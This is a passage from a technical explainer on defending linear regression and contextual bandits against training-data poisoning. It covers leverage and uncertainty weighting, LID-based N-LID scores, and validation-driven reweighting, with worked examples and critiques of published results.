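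The larger problem is the number of features. Yu and colleagues report that both methods have a breakdown point of at most 1/(d + 1), where d is the number of parameters. This limit is one half for a line through the origin, but about 0.6% for the Warfarin data, which have 167 features and therefore 168 parameters with an intercept. The breakdown point concerns unbounded errors, and an attacker who stays within the range of the clean data can't cause those. Even so, the low limit means that these methods offer no worst-case protection at the poisoning rates in most experiments.

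Leverage weights also lower precision on clean data, because they downweight good leverage points along with bad ones. According to Yu and colleagues, a later one-step version of Schweppe's method raises the breakdown point to one half and keeps 95% efficiency. But it has to start from a least trimmed squares fit, which again requires finding a good subset of the data.

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2020), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, first remove samples with outlying features until the remaining features vary about equally in every direction, then run Huber regression on what is left. An attacker who wants high leverage has to get past the filter, and one who keeps the features ordinary can corrupt only the responses, which Huber regression was designed to handle. They prove that the combination is close to the best possible even when the attacker corrupts both features and responses.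 This result requires the defender to know the covariance of the clean features, and the guarantee is weaker if the defender knows it only roughly.

Pensia and colleagues cite Huber in support of this approach. He doubted that methods with a high breakdown point were the right answer to groups of leverage points, and thought the statistician's task was "not to suppress them, but to disentangle them".

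### Weights for data that arrive in sequence

The most developed theory of feature-based weights comes from a different setting, in which a learner makes decisions as the data arrive. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, give the example of pay-per-click advertising with click fraud. In each of K rounds, a website chooses one of a set of adverts, each described by d features, and observes a response, called the reward. The expected reward is a linear function of the features, with unknown parameters θ*. An adversary sees the choice and the reward, and can change the reward before the website observes it, but can't change the features.

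Regret measures the learner's performance. In each round, it is the expected reward of the best available option minus that of the chosen option, and the total regret is the sum over all K rounds. A learner that never improves has regret proportional to K. The adversary's strength is the corruption budget C, the sum of the absolute changes to the rewards. Unlike the poisoning rate, C depends on the size of each change, so ten changes of 0.1 use as much of the budget as one change of 1.

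The learner estimates θ* by weighted ridge regression, with λ in place of Nλ. Before round k, it has accumulated the matrix

A_k = λI + Σ_{i<k} β_i x_i x_iᵀ.

The uncertainty of the new sample is u_k = √(x_kᵀA_k⁻¹x_k), and its weight is

β_k = min(1, c/u_k),

where c is a threshold that the learner sets. If c is very large, every weight is 1 and the method reduces to ordinary ridge regression.

Uncertainty is closely related to leverage, and u_i would equal √h_i if A contained every sample at full weight and no penalty. Uncertainty measures how unfamiliar a sample is, so a sample with large features can still have low uncertainty if the learner has seen many like it. Suppose there is one feature, λ = 1, and the learner has already seen 99 samples at x = 1 with full weight. A new sample at x = 1 then has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one at x = 10 has an uncertainty of 1. If the 99 earlier samples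 had been at x = 10 instead, another sample there would also have an uncertainty of about 0.1.

### Why the weights cap the damage

Write each response as y_i = θ*ᵀx_i + η_i + δ_i, where η_i is noise and δ_i is the adversary's change, so that C = Σ|δ_i|. By the closed formula for the weighted fit, the adversary's changes shift the fitted parameters by

s = A_k⁻¹ Σ β_i x_i δ_i.

He and colleagues measure the size of this shift by √(sᵀA_k s), which gives more importance to directions in which the learner has plenty of data. The bound takes three steps:

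√(sᵀA_k s) ≤ Σ |δ_i| β_i √(x_iᵀA_k⁻¹x_i) ≤ Σ |δ_i| β_i u_i ≤ cC.

The first step uses the triangle inequality to bound the size of a sum by the sum of the sizes. The second holds because A only grows as samples arrive, so its inverse shrinks and an old sample's uncertainty can't be higher now than it was in its own round. The last step holds because the weighting rule keeps β_i u_i at or below c.

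The adversary can therefore change the prediction for any x by at most cC times the uncertainty of x. Without weights, the same argument has to use the largest uncertainty any sample could have, which doesn't shrink as the learner collects more data.

The cap suggests making c tiny, but small weights also throw away information. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is at most the product of two quantities. One is the possible error in the parameters, √d + cC. The other is the total uncertainty of the options chosen, √(dK) + d/c, which grows as c falls because the learner gains less from each sample. Setting c to about √d/C balances them and gives a regret of order

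d√K + dC.

The first term is the bound with no adversary, and the second is what corruption adds. The bound for an earlier weighted method had dC√K in place of dC. With K = 10,000 rounds and a corruption budget of C = 100, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is 200d and the old one is 10,100d. Earlier work had shown that both terms are unavoidable, so no algorithm can do substantially better than the new bound.

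This choice of c requires knowing C. If the learner uses an estimate instead, the bound holds with the estimate in place of C, provided the estimate is at least the true budget. If the estimate is too low, He and colleagues can guarantee only regret proportional to K. They suggest an estimate of √K, which keeps the regret at order d√K for any budget up to √K.

They also prove that a cleverer algorithm couldn't avoid this weakness. Suppose the first of d options gives a reward of 1/4 and the others give 1/8. An algorithm that does well here will rarely try the second option. Now suppose the second option actually gives 3/8, but the adversary lowers its reward to 1/8 whenever the learner tries it. This uses little of the adversary's budget because the learner rarely tries that option. The learner can't distinguish the two cases, so it misses the best option in nearly every round. An algorithm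 with near-optimal regret on clean data can therefore fail completely once the adversary's budget reaches the order of √K.

### Beyond linear models

In a nonlinear model there is no matrix A from which to compute the uncertainty. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, replace it with a measure of disagreement. They consider all the functions that are still plausible given the data and compare each with the current fit f̂. The uncertainty of a new sample x is the largest value of

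|f(x) − f̂(x)| / √(λ + Σ β_i (f(x_i) − f̂(x_i))²)

over those functions f. It is high if a function can agree closely with the current fit on all the earlier samples and still differ from it on the new one. The weight is again min(1, c/u).

Their regret bound has the same form, a term for clean data plus a term proportional to C, but the eluder dimension replaces the number of features. The eluder dimension is roughly the length of the longest sequence of samples in which each one adds new information. For linear models, the bound reduces to that of He and colleagues. The method is practical only if the learner can solve the weighted regression efficiently, which isn't guaranteed for every class of functions.

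*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (Kim, Lee and Yun, 2026) adapts these weights to generalised linear models, in which a curve such as the logistic function turns the linear prediction into an expected response. According to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), most of the theory still assumes that extreme noise values are very rare.

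### Fixed training sets

The samples in a fixed training set have no order, so each weight depends on all the others. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) find the weights by iteration, starting with every weight at 1. They compute the uncertainties, update the weights, and repeat until no weight falls by more than half in a single pass. They prove that the resulting weights limit the effect of corruption to 2cC, twice the cap in the sequential case.

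The table shows the procedure on the four points with c = 0.2 and no ridge penalty.

| Pass | β of (1,1) | β of (2,2) | β of (3,3) | β of (10,−10) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.754 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.21 | −0.304 |
| 2 (stopping rule met) | 1 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.11 | −0.260 |
| Limit | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.064 | −0.250 |

The first pass makes most of the correction, but the slope is still negative and the shift in the fit exceeds the cap. The poisoned response is 20 below the true line, so C is 20 and the cap, cC, is 4, while the shift, measured as before, is about 7.5. This happens because the first pass computes uncertainties from the unweighted feature matrix, where the poisoned sample's own large feature makes its uncertainty too low. He and colleagues' proof assumes the weighted matrix. In the limit of repeated passes, the weights are consistent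 with one another and the shift is exactly 4.

The fit therefore satisfies the cap but is still badly wrong. Lowering c doesn't help, because any value up to 0.25 gives the same slope of −0.25. The weights are proportional to 1/x in the limit, but a sample's share of the fit depends on its weight times x², so the poisoned sample's share is 10 out of 1 + 2 + 3 + 10, or 62.5%. The guarantee is useful when the budget is small compared with the amount of clean data, and three clean samples are far too few for a change of 20.

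Ye, Yang and colleagues also tested the idea with neural networks that learn to control three simulated robots from recorded data. An attacker had corrupted either the rewards or the recorded movements, at random or deliberately. The researchers trained ten networks and gave less weight to samples on which the networks disagreed. Across the twelve combinations of robot and attack, the average score was 2,213, compared with 1,084 for the same method with constant weights. The gain was only 7% for a walking robot with randomly corrupted movements, but the score for another robot under deliberate reward attacks rose from 243 to 1,017. These scores measure robot performance, not regression error, and the researchers tuned c by experiment because they had no corruption budget from which to calculate it.

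### When large features are the most useful

All of these rules treat unusual features as a risk. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, show that unusual features can instead be the best protection available. In their model, the features are clean and each response is corrupted with the same probability ε. The attacker can see the features and replace a corrupted response with any value.

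For a line through the origin, we can estimate the slope from many samples at the same x by dividing their median response by x. If an attacker replaces 10% of the responses with enormous values, the median moves by only about 0.14 standard deviations of the noise. This changes the slope by 0.14 standard deviations at x = 1, but by only a tenth as much at x = 10. Samples with large features therefore give a more accurate slope, even though the attacker has corrupted the same share of them.

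For a single feature, Diakonikolas and colleagues turn this idea into a simple estimator that discards every sample with |x| below a threshold t and chooses the slope that minimises the sum of absolute residuals on the rest. This is the reverse of leverage weighting, since samples near the centre get a weight of 0 and outlying ones keep a weight of 1. Raising t reduces the effect of the corruption but leaves fewer samples to average out the noise, so the best t depends on ε and the size of the dataset. As the dataset grows, t can grow too, and the error falls towards zero even if ε stays fixed. The estimator works better when the features have a wide spread with many extreme values.

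With many features, choosing samples by their overall size no longer works. If the features are independent and normally distributed, almost all samples lie at about the same distance from the centre. The estimator has to search each direction separately for large values, and Diakonikolas and colleagues give strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can achieve the same gain.

The result also depends on the attacker corrupting the same share of responses at every x. If the attacker can choose which samples to corrupt, with only the overall share fixed at ε, the advantage disappears. They can concentrate the corruption on the samples with large features, which are the ones the estimator keeps. On the four points, a threshold of t = 5 would leave only (10,−10) and give a slope of −1.

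This explains why He and colleagues recommend the opposite, even though their adversary can't change the features either. Their adversary chooses which rounds to attack and can use its whole budget on the few unfamiliar samples that matter most. Müller and colleagues' attack on the Warfarin data is also selective, picking samples with responses near one end of the range.

A defender should work out what an attacker could alter before deciding how to treat unusual features. If a hospital measures the features itself and a fault corrupts responses independently of the patient, the hospital should be least willing to discard patients with unusual features. If outside contributors submit complete records, as they did for the Warfarin dataset, they can choose the features as well as the responses, so a high-leverage record should get a low weight unless there is an independent reason to trust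 it.

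## Can distances to nearby samples reveal the poisoned ones?

Leverage compares a sample's features with those of the whole training set. A defender can instead compare each sample with its nearest neighbours, the samples with the most similar features. Neither comparison requires a fitted line. Weerasinghe and colleagues' 2020 defence uses distances between samples to score each one, converts the scores into weights and fits a weighted ridge regression once. One version needs no trusted data, no examples of the attack and no estimate of the poisoning rate.

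### Local intrinsic dimensionality

The score starts from the number of dimensions that the data seem to have around a given sample. If samples lie evenly on a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle around one of them quadruples the number of samples inside. In a solid block, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies the number by eight. If the number grows from V₁ to V₂ as the radius grows from r₁ to r₂, the dimension is

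m = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁).

This gives ln 4/ln 2 = 2 for the sheet and ln 8/ln 2 = 3 for the block. The answer for the sheet is still 2 if the sheet lies in a space of 274 features.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) applies the same calculation to the immediate surroundings of one sample. Let F(r) be the probability that a randomly drawn sample lies within distance r of it, and F′(r) the derivative. The LID is the value that

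r F′(r) / F(r)

approaches as r shrinks to zero. If F(r) is proportional to r^m, this ratio equals m at every distance.

A defender doesn't know F, so Weerasinghe and colleagues estimate the LID from the distances r₁, …, r_k to the sample's k nearest neighbours, where r_k is the largest:

LID = −1 / [(1/k) Σ ln(r_i/r_k)].

For example, a sample's four nearest neighbours might be at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. Dividing each distance by the largest gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The logarithms of these average −0.59, so the LID is about 1.69. For distances of 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, the logarithms average −0.118 and the LID is about 8.47.

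The LID estimate is low when some neighbours are much closer than others, and high when all are about equally far away. A lone outlier is about equally far from every point in the main cloud of data, so it should have a high LID. *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that outliers tend to have high LIDs in practice.

The LID depends only on the ratios between the distances, so it does not measure how far away a sample is. Multiplying all four distances by ten leaves it unchanged. But a single close neighbour can change it a lot. Moving the nearest neighbour in the second example from a distance of 3 to 0.5 lowers the LID from 8.47 to 1.77.

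### Comparing a sample with its neighbours

LID varies across a dataset even without an attack, so Weerasinghe and colleagues divide the mean LID of a sample's k nearest neighbours by the sample's own LID. They call this the neighbourhood LID ratio, or N-LID. It is close to 1 when the sample's LID is similar to its neighbours' average. A sample with an LID of 1.69 whose neighbours average 8.47 has an N-LID of about 5. If the two values were swapped, the N-LID would be about 0.2.

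*Novel Defenses Against Data Poisoning in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Weerasinghe, 2019), a doctoral thesis that includes the same study, illustrates the calculation with a poisoned sample whose N-LID is 2.89. Of the eleven LID values in the diagram, the poisoned sample's own must be 5.22, because the other ten average 15.07 and 15.07/5.22 is 2.89.

When 20% of the house-price training data was poisoned, the poisoned samples tended to have higher N-LIDs than the clean ones, although the two distributions overlapped. The defence therefore gives low weights to samples with high N-LIDs.

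### Turning scores into weights

One way to set the weights requires examples of poisoned samples. The defender can get them by simulating an attack or by asking an expert to label part of the data, or can assume from experience how the scores are distributed. This gives two probability densities for N-LID, p_n for clean samples and p_a for poisoned ones. The likelihood ratio of sample i is

Λ_i = p_n(N-LID_i) / p_a(N-LID_i).

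A ratio of 4 means that a score like this is four times as common among clean samples as among poisoned ones. The ratio does not depend on how rare poisoned samples are. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a sample with a ratio of 1 is still 95% likely to be clean.

Weerasinghe and colleagues limit the ratios to between 0 and 1, so that no sample gets extra influence, and then fit a smooth curve to them:

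β_i = 0.5(1 − tanh(a·N-LID_i − b)).

Because tanh rises from −1 to 1, the weight falls from 1 to 0 as N-LID rises, and it equals 0.5 when N-LID is b/a. With made-up values of a = 2 and b = 5, a sample with an N-LID of 1 would get a weight of 0.998, and the poisoned sample from the thesis, with an N-LID of 2.89, a weight of 0.17.

Weerasinghe and Alpcan (2020), in *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, use a similar comparison to weight samples for support vector machines, a type of classifier, and report that it lowers error rates by 10% on average. But Weerasinghe acknowledges that the method has limited practical use because it assumes so much knowledge of the attack.

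The alternative, which needs no examples, is to rescale the N-LIDs so that the lowest in the training set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Each sample's weight depends only on this scaled score, v. Weerasinghe and colleagues tried three curves relating weight to v, all of which give the lowest-scoring sample a weight of 1 and the highest-scoring sample 0.

| Scaled score v | Concave: 1 − v² | Linear: 1 − v | Convex: 1 − √(2v − v²) |
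|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both the paper and the thesis print the linear weight as 1/v, which must be a mistake. The accompanying text describes a line that falls from 1 to 0, but 1/v is undefined at v = 0 and is at least 1 for every other score. The formula 1 − v fits the description.

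The concave curve keeps most clean samples close to full weight but leaves many poisoned ones with substantial influence. The convex curve sharply reduces the weight of any sample that looks slightly suspicious, including many clean ones. If the scaled scores were evenly spread between 0 and 1, the average weight would be 0.67 with the concave curve and 0.21 with the convex one. Weerasinghe and colleagues say they chose the two curved formulas arbitrarily, to illustrate this trade-off.

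### The 2020 experiment

Weerasinghe and colleagues tested the defences on five datasets. House contains house prices and Loan contains loan interest rates, as in the 2018 tests of TRIM. Grid describes the stability of a simulated electricity grid, and Machine describes the performance of computer hardware. OMNeT comes from a simulated radio network in which listening devices record encrypted transmissions. A regression model then gives each transmitter a risk score between 0 and 1. Hostile transmitters could poison that model by changing their transmission patterns while the listeners collect training data.

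The attack was the white-box search by Jagielski and colleagues, at poisoning rates of up to 20%. All responses lie between 0 and 1, and the attack's two variants differ in the initial values of the poisoned responses. IFlip replaces a response y with 1 − y. BFlip, which is usually more damaging, also rounds the result to 0 or 1. A response of 0.3 therefore starts at 0.7 under IFlip and at 1 under BFlip.

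The table shows how each defence changed the average MSE compared with the undefended model.

| Dataset | Features | Likelihood ratio, BFlip | Likelihood ratio, IFlip | Convex curve, BFlip | Convex curve, IFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 274 | −87.3% | −84.2% | −66.8% | −67.7% |
| OMNeT | 111 | −20.5% | −29.4% | +0.3% | −3.5% |
| Loan | 88 | −7.5% | −4.8% | −12.2% | −8.6% |
| Grid | 12 | −4.3% | −0.9% | −2.8% | −0.1% |
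| Machine | 6 | −80.6% | −71.6% | −76.1% | −76.6% |

The convex version did well on House and Machine without any examples of the attack, and it beat the likelihood-ratio version on Loan, but it barely helped on OMNeT. The likelihood-ratio weights use the same N-LIDs and cut the error on OMNeT by 20% to 29%, so the N-LIDs must contain some useful information about which samples are poisoned there, and the convex curve seems to have converted them into the wrong weights.

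Weerasinghe and colleagues preferred the convex curve because its average MSE was lower than that of the other curves, by 58% on House, 51% on Machine, 47% on OMNeT and 9% on Loan. On OMNeT, however, the convex version's error was about the same as the undefended model's. If both comparisons use the same averages, at least one of the other curves must have nearly doubled the undefended model's error, which would make a poor choice of curve worse than no defence.

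On OMNeT, with 20% of the data poisoned under BFlip, the attack changed the undefended model's risk scores by at least 10% for 45.5% of transmitters and by 50% for 10.8%. With likelihood-ratio weights, no transmitter's score rose by more than 10%. These results are not directly comparable, because the undefended figures include changes in both directions. The defended figure covers only increases, although a hostile transmitter would want its score to fall.

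The convex version took between 10 and 86 times as long as an undefended ridge fit, and the likelihood-ratio version between 15 and 199 times. The convex version was the fastest defence in eight of the ten tests, and only Huber regression on Grid was faster. It is fast because it computes the scores once and never refits the model. It would lose this advantage on large datasets, since the number of distances grows with the square of the number of samples. A training set of 1,050 samples has about 550,000 pairs, and one ten times as large has about 55 million. Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest estimating each LID within a random subset of the data. But a subset leaves out many of a sample's closest neighbours, and a single close neighbour can determine the estimate.

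Because the weights don't depend on the model, a defender can reuse them with other methods. Weerasinghe and colleagues trained neural networks on data poisoned to damage ridge regression, and with likelihood-ratio weights the networks' error hardly increased at poisoning rates of up to 20%. They did not report the same test for the convex version, which a defender without examples of the attack would have to use.

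### Few features or little damage?

Weerasinghe and colleagues describe the gains on Grid and Machine as relatively small and suggest that N-LID works less well with few features. They argue that LID can't exceed the number of features, so when there are few features, the LIDs of clean and poisoned samples can't differ much. On Grid, the LIDs of the two groups overlapped heavily.

This explanation doesn't fit Machine, which has only six features but had some of the largest improvements. The "up to 76%" reduction in the paper's abstract matches the convex version's result on Machine. The estimated LID can also exceed the number of features. For example, a sample with a single feature and neighbours at distances of 7, 8 and 9 has an estimated LID of 8.1. Grid has 12 features, and the thesis's plot of its LID estimates extends to 14.

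A simpler explanation for the small gains on Grid is that the attack did little damage there. Weerasinghe and colleagues report the following increases in the undefended model's MSE.

| Dataset | Printed increase, BFlip | Printed increase, IFlip |
|---|---|---|
| House | 25.6% | 14.56% |
| Machine | 20.75% | 20.15% |
| Loan | 0.50% | 0.27% |
| Grid | 0.46% | 0.01% |

These figures can't be percentages if the other results are right. After an increase of 25.6%, an 87% reduction would leave the defended model with about 16% of the clean model's error. The figures make more sense as multiples, which would mean that the error rose roughly 26-fold on House, and on Grid by 46% under BFlip and 1% under IFlip. This is an inference, but the order of the datasets is the same either way. The attack did far more damage on House and Machine than on Loan and Grid, and the defences also reduced the error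 most on House and Machine.

If the numbers are multiples, a defence that restored the clean model's error could have reduced the MSE on House by 96%, but on Grid by only 1% under IFlip. Under BFlip, it could have reduced the MSE on Grid by up to 32%, but the N-LID defences reduced it by only 3% to 4%. The overlap between clean and poisoned samples may explain that shortfall.

### Does a high score identify outliers?

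A high N-LID means a sample's LID is lower than its neighbours'. This is odd for a defence against outliers, which tend to have high LIDs.

The reversal arises because Weerasinghe and colleagues modelled N-LID on the local outlier factor (LOF). As Anderberg and colleagues explain, LOF divides the average density around a sample's neighbours by the density around the sample. A lone outlier is in a sparse region, so the denominator is small and the score is high. N-LID replaces density with LID in the same fraction. LID is high for a lone outlier, so the denominator is large and the score is low.

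The four-point example shows the effect, using the features alone and counting all three other samples as neighbours.

| Sample | Distances to the others | LID | N-LID | Convex weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1, 2, 9 | 0.81 | 4.03 | 0.007 |
| (2,2) | 1, 1, 8 | 0.72 | 4.56 | 0 |
| (3,3) | 1, 2, 7 | 0.94 | 3.43 | 0.033 |
| (10,−10) (poisoned) | 7, 8, 9 | 8.13 | 0.10 | 1 |

The poisoned sample keeps its full weight, and the clean ones lose almost all of theirs. The slope falls from −0.754 to −0.994, and the MSE on the clean samples rises from 14.4 to 18.6. A simplified version of LOF with two neighbours correctly gives the poisoned sample a higher score (6) than the clean ones (at most 1.5). Four points are far too few for a reliable LID estimate, and Weerasinghe and colleagues used between 10 and 99 neighbours. But any poisoned sample that lies far from all the others would also keep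 its full weight.

Work from the same group supports treating a high LID as the warning sign. Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, consider a clean sample that an attacker moves to a new position. Let d₁ be the distance from the new position to the old one, and d₂ the distance from the new position to some other clean sample further away. Close to a sample, F(r) grows roughly as r to the power of the LID, so the LID at the new position is approximately

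ln(F(d₂)/F(d₁)) / ln(d₂/d₁).

If the attacker moves the sample far enough, the two distances become nearly equal and the denominator approaches zero, which pushes the LID up. The numerator can also shrink, so the formula alone doesn't prove that the LID rises. It did rise in tests that moved 50 images from each of two standard datasets further and further from their starting points. *Closing the BIG-LID*, by Weerasinghe, Abraham and colleagues, presents a defence that also treats samples with a high LID as suspicious.

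Yet the N-LID defences cut the error on House and Machine by two thirds or more. A plausible reason is that the poisoned samples had other poisoned samples nearby, though this is an inference that Weerasinghe and colleagues did not test. The attack moves many samples in directions that damage the same model, and the permitted range of each feature limits how far they can move, so some could end up in small clusters. The diagram in the thesis is consistent with this. Three of the poisoned sample's ten neighbours have LIDs of 4.83, 5.06 and 5.62, close to its own 5.22, while the other seven range from 13 to 27.

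The companions could also be clean. The attack starts from copies of clean samples, so a poisoned sample stays close to its original if the attack moves it only a short way. The original would then have a low LID too, and the defence would also reduce its weight.

Either explanation would reconcile the 2020 results with the 2021 theory, which covers a single moved sample among clean ones. N-LID may be detecting crowded samples rather than isolated ones. Anderberg and colleagues note that an unusually high concentration of data at a point can be as anomalous as an unusually low one, although their method detects only sparse regions.

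If so, an attacker who knows about the defence could evade it in two ways. The first is to place poisoned samples far from each other and from the clean data, like the poisoned sample in the four-point example. The second is to put more than k poisoned samples in one tight cluster. Each one's neighbours would then also be poisoned and have similar LIDs, so its N-LID would be close to 1. At a poisoning rate of 20%, 840 clean House samples would come with 210 poisoned ones, enough for two clusters of more than 99 each. Weerasinghe and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack on N-LID.

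An attacker might also change only the responses, as Müller and colleagues do for otherwise realistic patients. The definition of N-LID uses only features, although the pseudocode also passes the responses to the calculation. If the distances ignore responses, the scores can't detect such an attack.

Weerasinghe and colleagues call the convex version "attack unaware" because it needs no examples of poisoned data. But they decided to treat high scores as suspicious after seeing how samples poisoned by this attack scored, and they chose the convex curve because it performed best against the same attack. Another attack might require a different curve, or require treating low scores as suspicious instead.

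### Clean samples that lose weight

The rescaling always produces a highest score, so at least one sample gets a weight of zero even if nobody has attacked the data. Under the convex curve, many others lose much of their weight too. If the scaled scores of 840 clean samples were evenly spread, their weights would add up to only about 180.

Weerasinghe and colleagues found that this did little harm on average. With no poisoned samples, the defended models had about the same error as the undefended one. They attribute this to redundancy, since the remaining data were enough to fit an accurate line. They suggest comparing the three curves in future studies where data are less redundant, as in nonlinear regression.

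An average can hide harm to particular groups, and the samples that lose weight are not random. For example, two visits by the same patient might produce almost identical records. Each record would then have one extremely close neighbour, which gives it a low LID and a high N-LID. Exact duplicates make N-LID undefined, because a distance of zero makes the estimated LID zero, and N-LID divides by that estimate.

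Near-duplicates can also weaken the defence against real poison, because the highest score sets the scale for all the others. Suppose the scores in a training set range from 0.5 to 5. A poisoned sample with an N-LID of 2.89 gets a convex weight of 0.12. If a pair of near-identical records raises the highest score to 20, that sample's weight rises to 0.52. An attacker could add such a pair on purpose, giving up the influence of two poisoned samples to increase that of the rest.

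## Can a validation set teach the learner which samples to trust?

All the weighting rules so far use only the training data, part of which the attacker controls. A defender who also has a validation set, samples kept out of the fit, can choose the weights that give the lowest error on it. A poisoned sample can have an ordinary residual and ordinary neighbours, but it still raises the error on clean data if the attack works.

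### How a weight affects the validation error

Let V be the MSE on m validation samples, where sample j has features z_j and residual e_j. The weighted fit satisfies Hθ = XᵀBy, with H = XᵀBX + NλI. Differentiating both sides with respect to β_i gives

x_i x_iᵀθ + H ∂θ/∂β_i = x_i y_i.

Because y_i − x_iᵀθ is the residual r_i, this becomes

∂θ/∂β_i = H⁻¹x_i r_i.

Raising a sample's weight therefore moves the parameters in the direction H⁻¹x_i, by an amount proportional to the sample's residual. The gradient of V with respect to θ is −(2/m)Σ e_j z_j, so by the chain rule

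∂V/∂β_i = −(2/m) (Σ e_j z_j)ᵀ H⁻¹x_i r_i.

If this derivative is positive, the sample is raising the validation error, and the defender should reduce its weight. The defender solves for H⁻¹Σ e_j z_j only once, then gets each sample's derivative from a single product.

In the four-point example, suppose the defender has one trusted sample at (1,1), separate from the training sample there. Its residual from the undefended line is 1.75, so V is 3.08.

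| Training sample | Residual from the undefended line | Derivative of V with respect to its weight |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1.75 | −0.05 |
| (2,2) | 3.51 | −0.22 |
| (3,3) | 5.26 | −0.49 |
| (10,−10) (poisoned) | −2.46 | +0.76 |

The sample (3,3) has the largest residual, so Huber's rule and TRIM both penalised it. The derivatives show that it is the clean sample most worth keeping and that only the poisoned sample should lose weight. Masking made the poisoned sample's residual small but did not change the direction in which that sample pulls the line.

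The derivative is accurate only for small changes in weight. It predicts that removing the poisoned sample would lower V by 0.76, but removal lowers it by 3.08, to zero. With no ridge penalty, removing a sample shifts the parameters by 1/(1 − h) times as much as the derivative predicts, where h is the sample's leverage. That factor is 8.1 for the poisoned sample. A defender who ranks samples once by their derivatives will therefore underestimate the effect of removing those with the highest leverage.

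Repeated small steps avoid this problem because the defender recomputes the derivatives after each change. With a step size of 1 and weights kept between 0 and 1, the first step cuts the poisoned sample's weight to 0.24, which gives a slope of −0.27. The second step cuts the weight to zero, which gives a slope of 1.

### Correcting responses instead of weights

Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, use trusted data to correct the training responses. Their method, DUTI, looks for the smallest set of changes after which the fitted model agrees with the trusted samples. If δ_i is the change to response i, DUTI minimises the sum of three terms:

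- the model's average squared error on the trusted samples, multiplied by a confidence level, which was 100 in all their experiments
- its average squared error on the training samples with their changed responses
- γ times the average absolute change, Σ|δ_i|/n, where n is here the size of the whole training set.

The last term keeps most of the changes at exactly zero. DUTI starts with the largest γ that still produces a change, then repeatedly halves it, flagging more samples each time. It stops once it has flagged more samples than a human expert is willing to check.

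For a sample at full weight, changing the weight by a small amount Δ has the same effect on the fit as moving the response by r_iΔ. However, the parameters in ridge regression depend linearly on the responses but nonlinearly on the weights. DUTI's problem is therefore convex and has a single solution, whereas the problem of choosing weights can have several local minima.

DUTI flags only the poisoned sample when applied to the four points with (1,1) as the trusted sample and no ridge penalty. As γ falls towards zero, the response it suggests for that sample approaches 10, which is on the true line.

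In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues drew 100 samples from a noisy sine curve and flipped its second peak from positive to negative, which corrupted 24 responses. The three trusted samples were all near one side of the flipped peak. The 25 samples that DUTI ranked as most suspicious included corrupted ones from throughout the peak. Ranking samples by the derivative of the trusted error with respect to each response found only the corrupted samples near the trusted ones and missed about half. Zhang and colleagues attribute the accuracy of DUTI's corrections to the second term, which favours responses that fit a smooth curve.

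In the general case, DUTI has to retrain the model at every step, and in 2018 it could handle only a few thousand training samples. It also relies on someone checking what it flags. Without that check, it may replace an unusual but correct response with one that fits the model better.

### Learned reweighting

For neural networks, solving the full two-level problem takes too much computation, because each change to the sample weights would require training the network again. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that chooses new weights at every training step instead. For each sample in a small training batch, the method compares the gradient of the sample's loss with the gradient of the validation loss. If the two point in similar directions, a step that helps the model fit the sample also lowers the validation loss.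 The sample's weight is proportional to the inner product of the two gradients, or zero if the product is negative, and the weights in each batch add up to 1.

For linear regression, the inner product is proportional to r_i x_iᵀΣ e_j z_j, which is the derivative above with its sign reversed and without H⁻¹. On the four points, starting from the undefended line, the weights are 0.07, 0.29 and 0.64 for the clean samples and 0 for the poisoned one. The poisoned sample's weight stays at zero as the slope rises towards 1.

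Ren and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, after mislabelling 40% of the training images. In one version, they spread the wrong labels over all the classes and gave the method 1,000 clean images. In the other, they assigned all the mislabelled images to the same class and gave the method 100 clean images.

| Training method | Test accuracy, labels spread over all classes | Test accuracy, labels moved to one class |
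|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 46.6% | 15.9% |
| All images, equal weights | 68.0% | 59.5% |
| All images, random weights | 86.1% | 69.5% |
| Equal weights, then further training on the clean images | 78.7% | 82.8% |
| Learned weights | 86.9% | 86.7% |

Random weights did almost as well as learned ones when the errors were spread evenly, so most of the gain there came from something other than identifying bad labels. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights make the network less likely to memorise individual samples. Learned weights did clearly better than random ones only when the errors followed a pattern. In that case, accuracy was only about 2% lower with 15 clean images, and using more than 100 brought no further gain. Training took about three times as long as usual.

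These label errors were random, not chosen by an attacker to do the most damage. Meta-Weight-Net later extended the same idea by training a small second network to convert each sample's loss into a weight, again guided by clean data. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) extends it to defenders who have no clean data, adapting an online reweighting algorithm to find some. It looks for a split of the training set where a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. In tests on image data, it selected a completely clean subset under a wide range of attacks.

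### Dividing the data without a validation set

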